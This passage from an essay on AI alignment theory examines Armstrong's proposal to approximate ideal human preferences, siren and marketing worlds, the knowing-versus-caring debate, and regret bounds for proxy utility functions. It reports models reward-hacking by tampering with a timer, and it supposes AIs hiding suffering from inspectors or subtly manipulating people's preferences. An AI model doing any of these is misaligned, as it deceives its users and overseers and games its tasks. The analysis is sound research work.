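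Armstrong describes how he might fall for one. The world looks complicated and a little frightening at first, with a hint of something deeper. As he studies it, it seems to confirm his half-formed ideas about what makes a life worthwhile, including some he didn't know he had. Each doubt he raises leads to a discovery that resolves it. He could go on studying it for years, feeling wiser all the time, while the AI hides the suffering in parts of the world too complex for any human to follow. A future universe is so vast, and people's ways of inspecting it so simple by comparison, that a world can pass all their checks and still have room for an enormous amount of misery.

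If siren worlds are possible, anyone who searches through every possible world for the one that looks best could find one, even without the evil AI in the thought experiment. Armstrong takes seriously the objection that good worlds should be more common, since a siren world needs extra machinery to hide its misery. But he thinks the search would still go wrong, because the highest-scoring worlds would be what he calls marketing worlds. These don't hide any deliberate evil, but they sacrifice everything else to making a good impression.

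Suppose an inspector compares two worlds by how happy their inhabitants appear. One contains independent people who are happy, and the other contains puppets whose controller can make them do or say anything. The puppets will score higher, because their controller can devote all their behaviour to looking happy, while the happy people spend time on other things. More checks don't solve the problem. If an automatic filter removes suspicious worlds first, the search will favour worlds that both pass the filter and look happy to the inspector.

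This argument assumes that the highest-ranked worlds look good at the expense of being good. If the most convincing way to appear happy were to be happy, those worlds would be fine. The assumption seems likely to hold when a search covers every possible world, since it would be a remarkable coincidence if the people who appeared happiest in all those worlds were actually happy.

Armstrong's remedy is to search less. Someone who chose at random among all the worlds they would call really great would probably get a good one, because worlds designed to impress are very rare. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions about humanity's future allow only about 33 million possible worlds, which are unlikely to include a marketing world unless one of the decisions is to switch on an AI that itself tries to impress inspectors. A commenter objected that accepting a lower score on what you measure does nothing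 to improve what you don't measure. That is correct, but the case for searching less depends on siren and marketing worlds being much rarer than acceptable worlds, which are themselves rare.

The premise that people recognise every disaster covers only disasters that somebody has described to them, so siren worlds are not quite a counterexample. If an honest guide told the inspector that people were being tortured beneath the beautiful city, the inspector would recognise the failure at once. But siren worlds do rule out building V_H by having an AI predict which worlds people would approve of after looking at them and rank worlds by that approval. The highest-ranked worlds would be the ones that are best at winning approval.

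### Badness that nobody could explain

In *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?*, Armstrong points out that people can take in only a finite number of descriptions, and far fewer without fundamentally changing their values. There is no reason to think that the worlds beyond this limit are all good. He therefore relies on summaries from a trustworthy AI, but even an honest AI might sometimes have nothing useful to say.

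A commenter asked for evidence that so few descriptions would leave people's values intact. Armstrong asked whether the commenter could sit through a ten-year lecture without their values changing. The commenter thought a lecture would mainly change people's views about means rather than their ultimate aims. Armstrong replied that in many areas people have no ultimate aim until someone presents them with a problem, and that they then form one, often because of how the problem was phrased, and stick to it. If he is right, an honest explanation may sometimes create the judgement it was supposed to inform. Ruth might be horrified by one guide's description of a strange world but content with another's, even if both were equally truthful.

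Another commenter compared bad worlds to true mathematical statements that have no proof. A world might be bad although no AI could show why, just as someone might know that a painting is bad without being able to explain it in formal language. Armstrong answered that this was what he feared. The painting example is less worrying than the mathematical one, because someone who can't explain why a painting is bad still recognises that it is, and the premise requires only recognition. The dangerous case would be a bad world that never seemed wrong to anyone who saw it or heard about it.

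Another weakness of Armstrong's summaries is that people may have to take them on trust. Suppose an AI tells Ruth that a world violates her wish for independence, in a way that emerges only after combining forty thousand of her partial preferences. If she trusts the AI, she has a reason to avoid that world, but she hasn't recognised the failure herself. Armstrong infers what the AI knows from what people can recognise, and this inference is circular if people can identify the disaster only by trusting the AI.

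People may also know what would make a world terrible but be unable to tell whether a given world has that feature. One commenter on Armstrong's proposal said that he valued positive conscious experiences but had no way to determine whether an arbitrary physical system was having any. A future full of computers running simulated people might be a paradise, or it might be a disaster in which nobody is conscious, and people could agree on this without being able to tell which it was. The commenter doubted that standard machine learning could extend his preference to such cases, and Armstrong agreed that it can't yet.

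### Losing human contact gradually

In a reply to *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?*, one commenter suggested that an AI could detect many terrible worlds without first working out everything that people value. The commenter distinguished worlds whose inhabitants suffer from worlds whose inhabitants are content but which we would dislike, such as the shallowly happy society in *Brave New World*. An AI could find the first kind by looking for suffering. Armstrong objected that this could be impossible if a superintelligence had deliberately hidden the suffering. The commenter accepted this, but still thought it an easier problem than defining human values.

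The commenter doubted that a contented but shallow society is a hellworld, since it sounds more like a future that could have gone better. The transition to it might still be terrible. People who value their individuality would suffer if forced to adapt to such a society, and an AI could detect that suffering without a full theory of their values.

Armstrong's loneliness example would fail this test. An AI that suddenly ended all human contact would cause immense distress, and everyone would know something had gone wrong. But if people gradually chose AI companions over one another, because companions never snub anyone or cancel at the last minute, human contact would decline without anybody suffering in the process.

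Ruth's preferences show how this could happen. She gives company a weight of 5 and quiet a weight of 4, and a film with a friend scores 7. An evening at home with an AI companion scores the full 4 for quiet, plus 5 times however much the companion counts as company, on a scale from 0 to 1. If it counts for nothing, the evening scores 4, the same as an evening alone. If it counts for more than 0.6, the evening beats the film. An AI could know both of Ruth's weights exactly and still not know whether to send her out or keep her in. People who reject universal loneliness without hesitation might disagree about how much the companion counts as company, even if they knew the same facts about her evenings.

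Gradual change makes the failure harder to notice. Suppose Ruth sees friends on 100 evenings a year, and each year she replaces five of them with evenings at home with the companion. After twenty years she sees nobody. If someone asked her every January whether the previous year had been a disaster, she would probably say no, because it was much like the year before and a little more comfortable. If someone asked her today whether she would like to spend the rest of her life without seeing another human being, she would probably also say no. The procedure that builds U_H collects both kinds of answer, and they conflict.

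Some people would probably object before the end. Ruth's sister may still want real visits, and she has fewer people to see each time somebody else stays at home with a companion. Those who care most about human contact would lose the most. Their distress would be a warning, but a weak one, because they would be a shrinking minority and an AI trying to relieve their loneliness could offer them better companions.

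A check against a fixed starting point would catch some of what the yearly questions miss. The criterion that no world without human contact may rank above the present one would reject the twentieth year, when Ruth sees nobody, but allow the nineteenth, when she still sees friends on five evenings. A stricter criterion could require at least fifty evenings, but somebody would have to choose that number, and people would disagree about it in a way they don't about zero.

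If AI companions drove people apart suddenly or against their will, people would recognise the outcome as a failure. The failure would not be obvious if the companions provided most of what people thought they wanted from one another, and the change was slow enough for people to get used to each step. This example does not depend on today's companions having that effect.

The date used to define U_H also matters. Armstrong defines U_H by a person's preferences at or around a particular moment, because preferences change. Ruth's U_H today might rank the twentieth year very low. If the AI recalculated U_H in that year, after two decades of easy company, the new version might rank a crowded party as the disaster instead.

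## Whether the AI acts on what it knows about human preferences

An AI could recognise every disaster that people recognise and still cause one. Armstrong's argument works only if V_H reflects what the AI recognises, and he doesn't say why it would. A commenter on his research agenda asked him about this.

### The exchange under the agenda

The commenter understood Armstrong to be proposing a special algorithm, separate from the AI, that would infer a person's preferences and combine them into a utility function, which the designers would then give to the AI. In that case, the commenter objected, the AI's intelligence gives no reason to think that the algorithm works well. If the function were wrong, a more intelligent AI would only pursue it more effectively. The commenter asked whether Armstrong meant the algorithm to be part of the AI and, if so, what he was assuming about the AI.

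Armstrong answered that the passage was about the value of approximating the ideal, since a smart AI with even an approximate U_H could produce much better outcomes than the default. The commenter then restated the argument that if the ideal synthesis is a good definition of human preferences, the AI can approximate the synthesis, and whatever utility function the AI arrives at should have no problems that people could identify.

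Under the restatement, the AI does the approximating, so its intelligence can improve the result. This fits the agenda as a whole. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the AI does most of the work of inferring human preferences, while people supply the assumptions, definitions and method of synthesis.

The commenter also asked how to tell an AI to optimise for what the ideal synthesis would say, and how anyone can be confident that the synthesis captures what people care about. On the first question, Armstrong said that people would give the AI a grounding, a definition of what they want, and a list of valid ways to approximate it. The grounding connects the terms in the definition, such as "preference", to things in the world. He compared the task to approximating full Bayesian updating, in which every probability is revised exactly as each new piece of evidence requires.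 No real program can do this for a very complex system, but researchers know what the exact answer would be and can design shortcuts to approximate it. On the second question, he pointed to the rest of the agenda, which argues that the synthesis does capture what people care about. He added that both questions needed more research.

Under his answer, people still have to get a lot right before the AI's intelligence can help, including the list of valid approximations. If that list allowed the AI to estimate Ruth's preferences from her complaints alone, the AI would learn a lot about her being snubbed at parties and very little about her Sunday lunches. It could then conclude that she would be happier without other people, even though it had followed its instructions perfectly.

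### Where the knowledge enters the decision

How much the AI's knowledge protects Ruth depends on how the designers connect that knowledge to the AI's goal. They could freeze the proxy before the AI becomes capable, have the AI keep revising the proxy as its best estimate of U_H, or tell the AI in words to follow the ideal.

Suppose Ruth's U_H gives a weight of 6 to avoiding the pain that other people cause her and a weight of 5 to company. A world of total isolation scores 1 for avoiding that pain, since nobody is left to hurt her, and 0 for company, for a total of 6. An ordinary world scores 0.7 and 0.9, for a total of 8.7, so U_H prefers it. But suppose the designers' early data consist mostly of complaints, and V_H gives company a weight of only 1. The ordinary world's total then falls to 5.1, while isolation's stays at 6, so V_H prefers isolation. V_H must give company a weight above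 2 to rank the two worlds correctly.

If the designers fix V_H at this point, nothing the AI learns later will change the ranking. Even if it works out from reading novels about solitude that the true weight is 5, and predicts exactly how horrified Ruth would be, it will still choose isolation, because V_H determines its choices and still has a weight of 1. Its knowledge of her horror affects only its planning. An AI that expects people to resist can prepare for it, so its understanding makes the disaster more likely.

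A fixed proxy could still be safe, because any weight above 2 would have been enough and most designers know that people dread isolation. But that safety would come from what the designers knew when they finished V_H, so Armstrong's inference from the AI's intelligence would give no further reason to expect it.

A fixed proxy also has to describe the world in terms the AI will keep using. One commenter on the agenda asked what U_H takes as input and whether that includes the AI's own internal state. The commenter noted that other approaches can let an AI learn the best model of the world through experience, but a utility function fixed from the start has to be defined before the AI has learned that model. For example, if V_H measures company by the number of people in a room, its output may be meaningless once the AI reasons about the world in some other way.

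The second design gives the AI U_H itself as its goal, through the definition, and treats V_H as its current estimate of U_H. The AI may start with the same weight of 1 for company, but it now treats the novels, the Sunday lunches and the remarks of Ruth's sister as evidence about what the synthesis would produce. This evidence raises its estimate of the weight, and once the estimate passes 2, the AI prefers the ordinary world. Its knowledge that people dread isolation directly affects the function it maximises, as Armstrong's argument requires.

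An AI that ended human contact while its estimate was still 1 could discover its mistake too late to undo it. This is unlikely for something as well known as the dread of isolation, but more likely for a preference that the AI can violate faster than it can discover.

The AI also needs the right rules about what counts as evidence, and Ruth's own protests are a hard case. Armstrong suggests in the agenda that, if people were confident that U_H was safe, they might want the AI to subtly manipulate a person's preferences towards it. His reason is that when a machine tells people their true preferences, they will probably reply that no machine can tell them that, and that their true preferences are slightly different. A commenter asked why the AI shouldn't let people object in this way and change U_H if they wanted to, and added that anyone who discovered the manipulation might rebel more and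 trust the AI less.

Each explanation of a protest will sometimes be correct. If Ruth objects to spending every evening at home, the AI may have underestimated how much she values company, or she may dislike being told what she wants. An AI that favoured the second explanation would lose one of its best sources of information about its errors. It would have a particular reason to favour that explanation if its designers had told it to protect U_H from Ruth's rebellious impulses.

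Another commenter argued that U_H exists only in the AI's model of the person. On this view, a human being is a cluster of atoms and has preferences only under some simplified description. Once the designers have chosen a model and a procedure for learning values, the AI has no further "actual preferences" to check its answer against. Armstrong agreed. It follows that more intelligence brings V_H closer to whatever the definition implies, even if the definition leaves out something Ruth cares about.

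### Telling the AI in words

A capable AI would understand what people mean by "human values", so the elaborate definition may not be necessary. One reader of the agenda suggested that researchers might not need to collect any partial preferences if they knew how to identify what human concepts refer to and how to find the same things in the AI's internal representation of the world. They might then be able to require that the AI's goal reflect what "human values" means to humans.

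There is a good argument for this design. Suppose a user tells an AI to maximise ethical goodness. If questioned straight afterwards, the user would say that goodness could include considerations they haven't thought of, that it doesn't include special treatment for their friends, and that its meaning wouldn't change if power corrupted them. A short command can therefore convey much of the speaker's moral outlook. A clearly wrong choice would be clearly wrong to the user too, so it wouldn't be what the user meant, and an AI that followed the user's meaning would avoid it.

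This is nearly the same inference as Armstrong's, with the advantage that it starts from an AI that tries to do what its user means. A command can't create such an AI, because telling an AI to obey the meaning of its instructions won't help if it doesn't already do so. Suppose Ruth tells her AI to do whatever a full synthesis of her preferences would rank highest. The AI may interpret this perfectly, and may even report that the synthesis would give company a weight of 5. Whether it then chooses the ordinary world depends on how its interpretation of a command affects its actions. Designers have to establish that connection through programming or training.

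### The dispute over knowing and caring

This problem was familiar well before Armstrong published his agenda. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, had argued that a machine which confused maximising human pleasure with putting everyone on a dopamine drip would misunderstand too much about the world to become powerful. He concluded that dumb AIs do not threaten humanity's existence. His argument resembles Armstrong's because both men infer from an AI's intelligence that it won't make an obvious mistake.

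Rob Bensinger, a writer associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Loosemore in 2013. MIRI is a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Bensinger agreed that a superintelligence would understand a wish such as "fulfil my values", probably better than the person who made it, but argued that understanding the wish doesn't make fulfilling it the AI's goal. In this dispute, an AI "cares" about something if that thing counts in favour of an option when the AI chooses. An AI might know that Ruth hates isolation as well as it knows the boiling point of water, without caring about either.

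Bensinger's argument depends on when programmers write the AI's goal. They write it for an early version of the AI, which he calls the seed, when neither they nor the seed fully understand human values. The seed then improves itself until it fully understands them, but it does so in ways that serve its original goal. It therefore gains this understanding too late to affect what the programmers wrote.

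Bensinger rejected the obvious remedy of telling the seed AI to replace its goal with a better one once it is wise enough to recognise one. The programmers would have to define in code what makes a goal better, and the AI would apply whatever criteria they wrote. If they knew how to write the right criteria, they would already have solved the problem they were trying to pass on to the AI.

A comment under *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* attributes the same view to Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. On this view, an AI with the goal of making humans happy would update its beliefs when people protested about the dopamine drip, and would understand that its programmers now regarded the goal as a mistake. But the protests would not change what it did, because nobody had programmed it to want what its programmers wanted.

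This describes the fixed proxy, and Bensinger did not think every design would fail in the same way. He distinguished an AI that follows the real meaning of instructions from one that works out people's preferences and satisfies them. He was doubtful about the first, because an AI could "do" what someone tells it in many ways, some of them dangerous. But he thought it clear that stable preferences built by the second method would produce a friendly AI. Armstrong's proposal uses the second method, so he and Bensinger disagree more about how hard the running estimate would be to build than about whether it would work.

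They also disagree about how exact the result must be. Bensinger called friendliness an all-or-nothing target and wrote that the world could be lost if one landmark on the programmers' map was slightly off, because an AI that edits its own half-good values is at least as likely to make them worse as better. This worry is serious for an AI whose goal is V_H itself, since it would judge every edit by the flawed V_H. It is less serious for an AI that aims at U_H and treats V_H as an estimate, because that AI has a reason to correct errors in V_H. The designers would still need a sound definition of U_H, because the AI would not correct errors in that definition.

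### Whether language models changed the problem

A decade after Bensinger's essay, language models could answer ordinary moral questions sensibly. Matthew Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that this should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. His claim was about specification, the problem of producing a function that people can use to distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. He did not claim that MIRI had expected AI to misunderstand human values.

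An AI that only understands human values may not provide such a function, because it might lie or stay silent. Barnett thought that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, provided something like one. People could ask it whether an outcome was good, and its answers were approaching the reliability of an average person's. He expected a later model that could also handle images and other media to serve as an adequate "human value function". He accepted that this wouldn't make an AI care about maximising the function, but argued that it would simplify the remaining task, since designers could point the AI at a definite object in a computer instead of at the whole of human value.

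Much of the dispute was about what MIRI had said in the past. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagined a device called the Outcome Pump, which brings about whatever future its user specifies. You ask it to move your mother further from the centre of a burning building, and it throws her out instead of carrying her to safety. The device has a button for users who regret the result, and it gives a hugely negative value to any future in which someone presses the button. As you reach for it, a burning beam falls and crushes you, so the device avoids the penalty without preventing the outcome you regret.

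Barnett took the story to be about how hard it is to get all of a person's judgements into a wish. He found the same concern in a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of MIRI, who used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares said the first difficulty was that Mickey's instruction left out other things Mickey cared about. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* also supports Barnett's reading, since it separates the challenge of formally specifying beneficial goals from that of building an agent that reliably pursues its goals.

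Barnett also quotes MIRI researchers' replies to this kind of argument. Soares recalled people saying that of course an AI could read Wikipedia, look at some humans and work out what it needed to know about value, and that the hard part was making it care. He has long held that most of the difficulty is in pointing a powerful AI at any chosen goal at all. MIRI's 2017 research agenda gives the example of people who learn that natural selection made sex pleasurable for the sake of reproduction. They understand the process that shaped them but do not adopt its "purpose", so they do not suddenly object to contraceptives.

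Bensinger conceded to Barnett's side that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people in general science, and said that this changed some of their models of AI. Yudkowsky later added a disclaimer to his essay. One reviewer of Barnett's post read the disclaimer as denying that the essay's story was a parable about AI, and found the denial implausible.

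According to the same reviewer, people in this debate knew in 2007 that a superintelligence could extract human values into a usable form, but they expected it to kill everyone before it was any help. The reviewer said they now had a system that could extract approximate values and was not dangerous enough to kill everyone. This answers part of Bensinger's argument about timing, because designers can use a model's understanding of values before they build anything more powerful. They no longer have to write the first goal without that understanding.

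In the loneliness example, this is a real improvement. Suppose a planning AI proposes worlds, a language model scores them, and the planner chooses the one with the highest score. The language model would take Ruth's dread of isolation into account and give universal isolation a very low score, so the planner would avoid it even if the planner didn't care about her. But the language model's scoring is still a fixed proxy, although a much better one. If the planner later came to understand people better than the language model did, its additional knowledge would again have no effect on its goal.

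Barnett thought that human-level moral judgement should be good enough and that demanding more was unreasonable. Others in the discussion replied that the more powerful the AI, the more exactly people need to specify its objective. Human-level judgement would be enough for Armstrong's argument if the planner proposed worlds like the ones people already know how to judge. A year later, Barnett restated his point in terms of behaviour, saying that people had imagined AI systems that pursued badly worded goals to their literal extremes, whereas language models usually do what their users mean.

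### A concept of what to approximate

Ku proposes reading values from a model of the brain. In the comments under *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, a commenter suggested inferring preferences from all sorts of data about people instead. Ku had no objection to using such data, or to using heuristics and approximations, in a practical version of the AI, but thought it important that the AI have an accurate concept of what these are supposed to approximate.

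The concept matters because different targets can fit the same data. Suppose one AI estimates what Ruth will say she wants, and another estimates what a synthesis of her present preferences would rank highest. Both learn from her messages, and for months they make the same recommendations. Then Ruth spends a year with an artificial companion and reports that she no longer misses her friends. The first AI can take her report as the answer, but the second still has to estimate whether the preferences she had before that year would endorse the change. Both AIs may understand her equally well, but they use that knowledge to estimate different things.

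Greater intelligence may not supply the right concept either. The commenter asked Ku to imagine Laplace's demon, a being with perfect knowledge of every particle in a person's brain. The demon could use physics alone to predict which button the person would press, without needing to think about wants or beliefs. Ku had argued that attributing such states to a brain can better explain its behaviour, and the commenter asked for whom that explanation was better. The commenter would want to tell the demon to "model me according to my own standards for intentionality", meaning the person's standards for what counts as a belief or a desire.

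A real AI is nothing like the demon, and one that learns from human writing will have a human concept of loneliness. But the example does show that predicting people well does not guarantee that an AI will describe them as they describe themselves. As a safeguard, Ku proposes testing directly whether what people mean by "ought" matches the theory in the AI. Ku would add other checks, such as having the AI show its work and testing it on unrelated philosophical problems.

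Christiano came to doubt his own 2012 definition for a different reason. He later said it wasn't clear that an AI capable of acquiring power could reason about anything so abstract. An AI needs to predict markets, machines and people to gain power, but not what a simulated brain would conclude after centuries of reflection.

This is a problem for Armstrong too, because U_H is also very abstract. An AI might be certain that Ruth dreads isolation but have almost no idea what a synthesis of millions of hypothetical judgements would produce. For her dread to improve V_H, the AI must treat it as evidence about the result. A person would make this connection immediately, but nobody has shown that an AI would when its goal is a formal definition it can't evaluate.

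Christiano's later version defines utility through questions that should be easier for the AI to answer. Some require the kinds of predictions about people that it already makes well, and others require predictions about the future that any AI seeking power would have to make. While their AI protects them, people say what they want their own future to look like, and they can pass the decision on to later people. Predicting whether Ruth would object to never seeing anyone again is much easier than predicting what she would conclude after three centuries alone.

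A commenter objected that a long chain of such decisions could end with a person living in a very unlikely future. An AI that seeks power has to predict likely futures, so it might know little about that person. Christiano replied that he was thinking of people as similar as possible to those who will actually exist, partly because he also distrusted the judgement of very alien humans.

He acknowledged that another problem would remain. People in one of these possible futures might become wiser and realise that something in their past had been bad, but keep quiet because correcting the mistake would mean they never existed. A Ruth who had happily spent twenty years with her companion could know that her younger self would have been appalled, and still have a reason not to say so.

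### Models that know better

Researchers can also look for the gap between knowledge and action in existing language models. In June 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported on models that engaged in reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without doing what the task was for. The models did this while stating that the user would not want it.

Suppose a model is asked to make a program run faster and is scored by a timer. It could improve the program, but it tampers with the timer instead. When asked, it correctly answers that the user wanted a faster program. Knowing what the user wanted did not stop the model from tampering, and better moral knowledge, of the kind that ordinary tests measure, would not obviously have helped either.

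A model can learn to tamper even if nobody writes a bad utility function into it, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. If the people or programs that assign the scores notice tampering, they can mark it down, and the model learns to avoid it. But training rewards any tampering they miss, however well the model could have explained why the user would object.

Such cases are compatible with Barnett's observation that language models usually do what their users mean. They are a problem for anyone who, like Armstrong, infers what an AI will do from what it knows. But they don't show that a model would end human contact. Tampering with a timer is a small offence, and a model's training data may include many examples of people doing something similar, whereas almost all the text there about universal isolation describes it as horrific.

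It is also unclear how much the models knew when they acted. A model may work out what the user would have wanted only when someone asks, just as a person absorbed in winning a game may not think about whether a move is fair until an opponent complains. If so, designers could have the model work out what the user would want before it acts, and use the answer to decide whether it proceeds. This would be a small version of Barnett's value function, with the model judging its own plans. If the model predicts that the user would object and acts anyway, designers would have to correct this through training.

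Training would work best for failures that overseers can see, such as a proposal to abolish human contact, which they would immediately mark down. But suppose Ruth rates each evening the AI arranges for her, and usually rates evenings with the companion slightly higher than evenings with her friends. Training on her ratings would teach the AI to keep her at home with the companion, even if it could predict that she would be horrified by the eventual result.

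## How a proxy can differ greatly from the ideal and still choose well

Suppose the designers have connected the AI's knowledge to its goal, so that it acts on its best estimate of what Ruth wants. That estimate, V_H, will still contain errors. Armstrong claims that the distance d(U_H, V_H) can be large while the world the AI brings about ranks highly according to U_H. Whether he is right depends on which errors V_H contains and on what d measures.

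### Regret and the 2e bound

Regret is the value, measured by the ideal utility function U_H, that an AI loses by choosing the world its proxy ranks first instead of the one U_H ranks first. If U_H assigns 100 to the best attainable world and 60 to the world the AI chooses, the AI's regret is 40.

The simplest guarantee about regret assumes that V_H is never wrong by more than some amount e, whatever the outcome. Let b be the attainable outcome that U_H ranks first, and c the one that V_H ranks first. Then:

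U_H(c) ≥ V_H(c) − e ≥ V_H(b) − e ≥ U_H(b) − 2e

The outer steps hold because the two functions differ by at most e on c and on b. The middle step holds because V_H scores c at least as high as b. The chosen outcome is therefore at most 2e worse than the best one.

The AI's choice can be worse than the best option by the full 2e. Ruth rates a film with a friend at 7 and a loud party at 5. If V_H rates both at 6, its error on each is 1, so e = 1, and the AI has no reason to prefer the film. If it picks the party, Ruth loses 2, or 2e.

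Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, prove the same bound for an agent that acts over many steps. Each step has a value between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts each later step by a further factor of γ, which is less than 1. If its utility function is wrong by at most e at every step, it loses at most 2e/(1 − γ) in total. The maximum possible total is 1/(1 − γ), so an error of 1% per step leads to a loss of at most 2% of the maximum. Even random errors can cause a substantial loss. In one simple environment, where a coin toss decides whether each score is too high or too low, the expected loss is a quarter of the worst-case loss.

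The bound assumes that the AI finds the outcome its proxy ranks highest. If it settles for one that scores up to δ less, its regret can rise to 2e + δ, and *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* derives a bound of this form. Whether the agent has a wrong goal or maximises imperfectly matters more if it can rewrite itself. Tětek and colleagues show that a perfect maximiser with a slightly wrong utility function loses no more by rewriting itself, because it only makes changes that serve that function. An imperfect maximiser may get steadily worse, with its worst-case loss growing by a factor of 1/γ at each step. With γ = 0.9, an agent that starts 0.01 short of the best possible total of 10 could be losing all 10 by step 67. This result slightly supports Armstrong's case, since errors in V_H need not compound. But it requires an AI that maximises V_H very well, and a thorough search is also more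 likely to find the outcomes that V_H badly overrates.

A real AI chooses between plans with uncertain results. The 2e bound still applies if the AI's probabilities are right, because the average of errors no larger than e is also no larger than e. *Finite approximations to coherent choice* (2012) also allows for wrong probabilities and expresses every error as a fraction, so the utility scale makes no difference. With small errors of ε in the utilities and δ in the probabilities, the relative shortfall grows by about 2(ε + δ). Errors of 3% and 2% would add about 10%.

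### Four possible worlds

An invented example shows how loose the bound can be. Suppose an AI can bring about any of four worlds. In the first, nobody ever meets anyone else. The second is today's world. In the third, people still meet but hurt one another less. In the fourth and best, people have the deepest relationships, which bring some grief.

| World | Ideal | Rough proxy | Rough proxy × 20, plus 40 | Pain-only proxy |
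|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total isolation | −100 | −5 | −60 | 0 |
| Today's world | 20 | 0 | 40 | −10 |
| Kinder contact | 60 | 3 | 100 | −4 |
| Best world | 100 | 1 | 60 | −6 |

The rough proxy is wrong about every world. Its largest error is 99, on the best world, so the bound allows a regret of 198. The ideal values span only 200, which means the bound barely rules out isolation. But an AI that maximised the rough proxy would choose kinder contact and lose only 40.

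Much of the apparent error comes from the scale. Multiplying the rough proxy by 20 and adding 40 leaves every choice the same, but the largest error falls from 99 to 40 and the bound falls from 198 to 80. The new bound guarantees that the AI will choose a world at least as good as today's.

Even this bound treats every error as if it made the choice worse. The exact regret is the amount by which the proxy underrates the best world, plus the amount by which it overrates the chosen world, minus the chosen world's lead on the proxy. The rough proxy underrates the best world by 99. It underrates the chosen world, kinder contact, by 57, which counts as an overrating of −57, and gives it a lead of 2. The regret is 99 − 57 − 2 = 40. Underrating both worlds does less harm than underrating the best world and overrating the chosen one, because the two errors partly cancel.

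An error that affects all the options equally cancels out when the options are compared. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies this for rewards learned from ratings. It assumes the true reward is the sum of a part that depends on the action and a part that depends only on the situation. For example, Ruth might rate every evening two points lower in winter, which would change her ratings but not which evening she should choose. A method that learns from the differences between ratings given in the same situation never has to model the winter effect. The paper's guarantee for a method that fits each rating separately can include an error that more data doesn't remove. However, learning from differences sometimes makes the estimates noisier, so it isn't always better.

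An error shared by every option in a situation cancels out only if the AI doesn't choose the situation. In Lee and colleagues' setup, situations arrive at random and the AI controls only its response. An AI that could choose whole worlds would also choose the situations in them, so a shared error could make it prefer the wrong situation.

The pain-only proxy represents Armstrong's loneliness example. Its largest error is 106, giving a bound of 212, so by this measure it is hardly worse than the rough proxy. But an AI that maximised this proxy would choose isolation, the only world without pain from other people, and lose 200. The largest error is therefore a poor choice for d, because it barely distinguishes a proxy that gives Ruth a kinder world from one that leaves her alone for life.

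### The screening condition

If the aim is only to avoid catastrophe, V_H just has to meet the screening condition, which is that it scores some attainable acceptable outcome above every attainable catastrophe. Its scores can otherwise be inaccurate.

To prove this, let a be that acceptable outcome. Whatever the AI chooses scores at least as high as a on the proxy, and every catastrophe scores lower than a, so the AI doesn't choose a catastrophe. If every outcome is either acceptable or catastrophic, the condition is also necessary. Without it, some catastrophe scores at least as high as every acceptable outcome, and the AI either chooses a catastrophe or avoids one only because of how it breaks a tie.

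Utility functions have no natural zero, so someone has to decide how bad a world must be to count as a catastrophe. If a catastrophe is any world that U_H ranks below today's, isolation is the only one in the table. The rough proxy meets the condition because it gives kinder contact 3 and isolation −5. It would still meet the condition if it gave kinder contact 3,000 or ranked today's world below isolation. The pain-only proxy fails because it gives isolation 0 and every other world a lower score.

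The 2e bound is one way to establish screening. If every catastrophe scores more than 2e below the best attainable world under U_H, choosing one would mean a regret of more than 2e, which the bound rules out. Screening is the weaker requirement, because a proxy can satisfy it even when e is huge.

This is the best way to make Armstrong's argument precise. A proxy that meets the screening condition can keep the AI away from catastrophe even if d(U_H, V_H) is enormous on most measures, so he doesn't need V_H to be close to U_H. His premises give some reason to expect V_H to score recognisable disasters low, but less reason to expect it to score some acceptable world higher, which the condition also requires. If V_H gave isolation −50 because people dread it, but gave every world with people in it −60 because people hurt one another, the AI would still choose isolation.

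Screening doesn't limit regret, however. A proxy that put today's world first would meet the condition but lose 80 compared with the best world.

The condition becomes more complicated when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the AI can either keep today's world for certain or try for kinder contact, with some chance of ending in isolation. The attempt is worth making if the chance of isolation is below 25% by the ideal values, or below 37.5% by the rough proxy's. At a 30% risk, the AI would make the attempt, because its expected value under the proxy is 0.6, against 0 for today's world. Under the ideal values, the attempt's expected value is 12, against 20 for keeping today's world.

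The rough proxy correctly ranks isolation last but scores it too high. The score would have to be −9 instead of −5 for the proxy to favour this gamble in the same cases as the ideal. When outcomes are uncertain, the condition has to apply to plans, and somebody has to decide how much risk of isolation makes a plan unacceptable. People who agree that isolation would be terrible may still disagree about how much risk is too much.

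### A fifth world

Suppose the AI can also create a world where people live contentedly with simulated companions and never meet another human being, and that U_H assigns this world −80. The rough proxy assigns it 8, because the inhabitants feel little pain and appear to have plenty of company.

An AI that maximised the rough proxy would now choose the companion world and lose 180. The proxy's earlier scores have not changed, and it misjudges the companion world by only 88, so its largest error is still 99 and the original bound is still 198. The AI would choose badly because the error of 88 is an overestimate. The exact regret is 99 for underrating the best world, plus 88 for overrating the companion world, minus the companion world's lead of 7 in proxy score.

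The rough proxy therefore meets the screening condition when the AI can reach four worlds but not when it can reach five. More capable AI systems can reach more worlds, so designers can't verify the condition once and then rely on it. Any new world could be a catastrophe that the proxy scores above every acceptable world, though new acceptable worlds can help if the proxy scores them highly enough.

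This proxy needs only a small correction. If its score for the companion world fell from 8 to 2, the AI would choose kinder contact again, even though the score would still be 82 too high. To find the problem, a designer would have to think of the companion world and check whether V_H ranks it above kinder contact, but they wouldn't need to know either world's exact value under U_H.

### EPIC, a distance that ignores scale

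Researchers have developed better measures of distance for reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error to earn reward. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The policy's return is the total reward it earns, with later rewards counting for less.

A useful measure of the distance between reward functions has to ignore their scale. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that measuring distance by simple subtraction makes a reward function far from a huge positive multiple of itself, although both rank every policy the same way. Subtraction also makes a function with tiny values very close to its own negative, which ranks policies in the opposite order.

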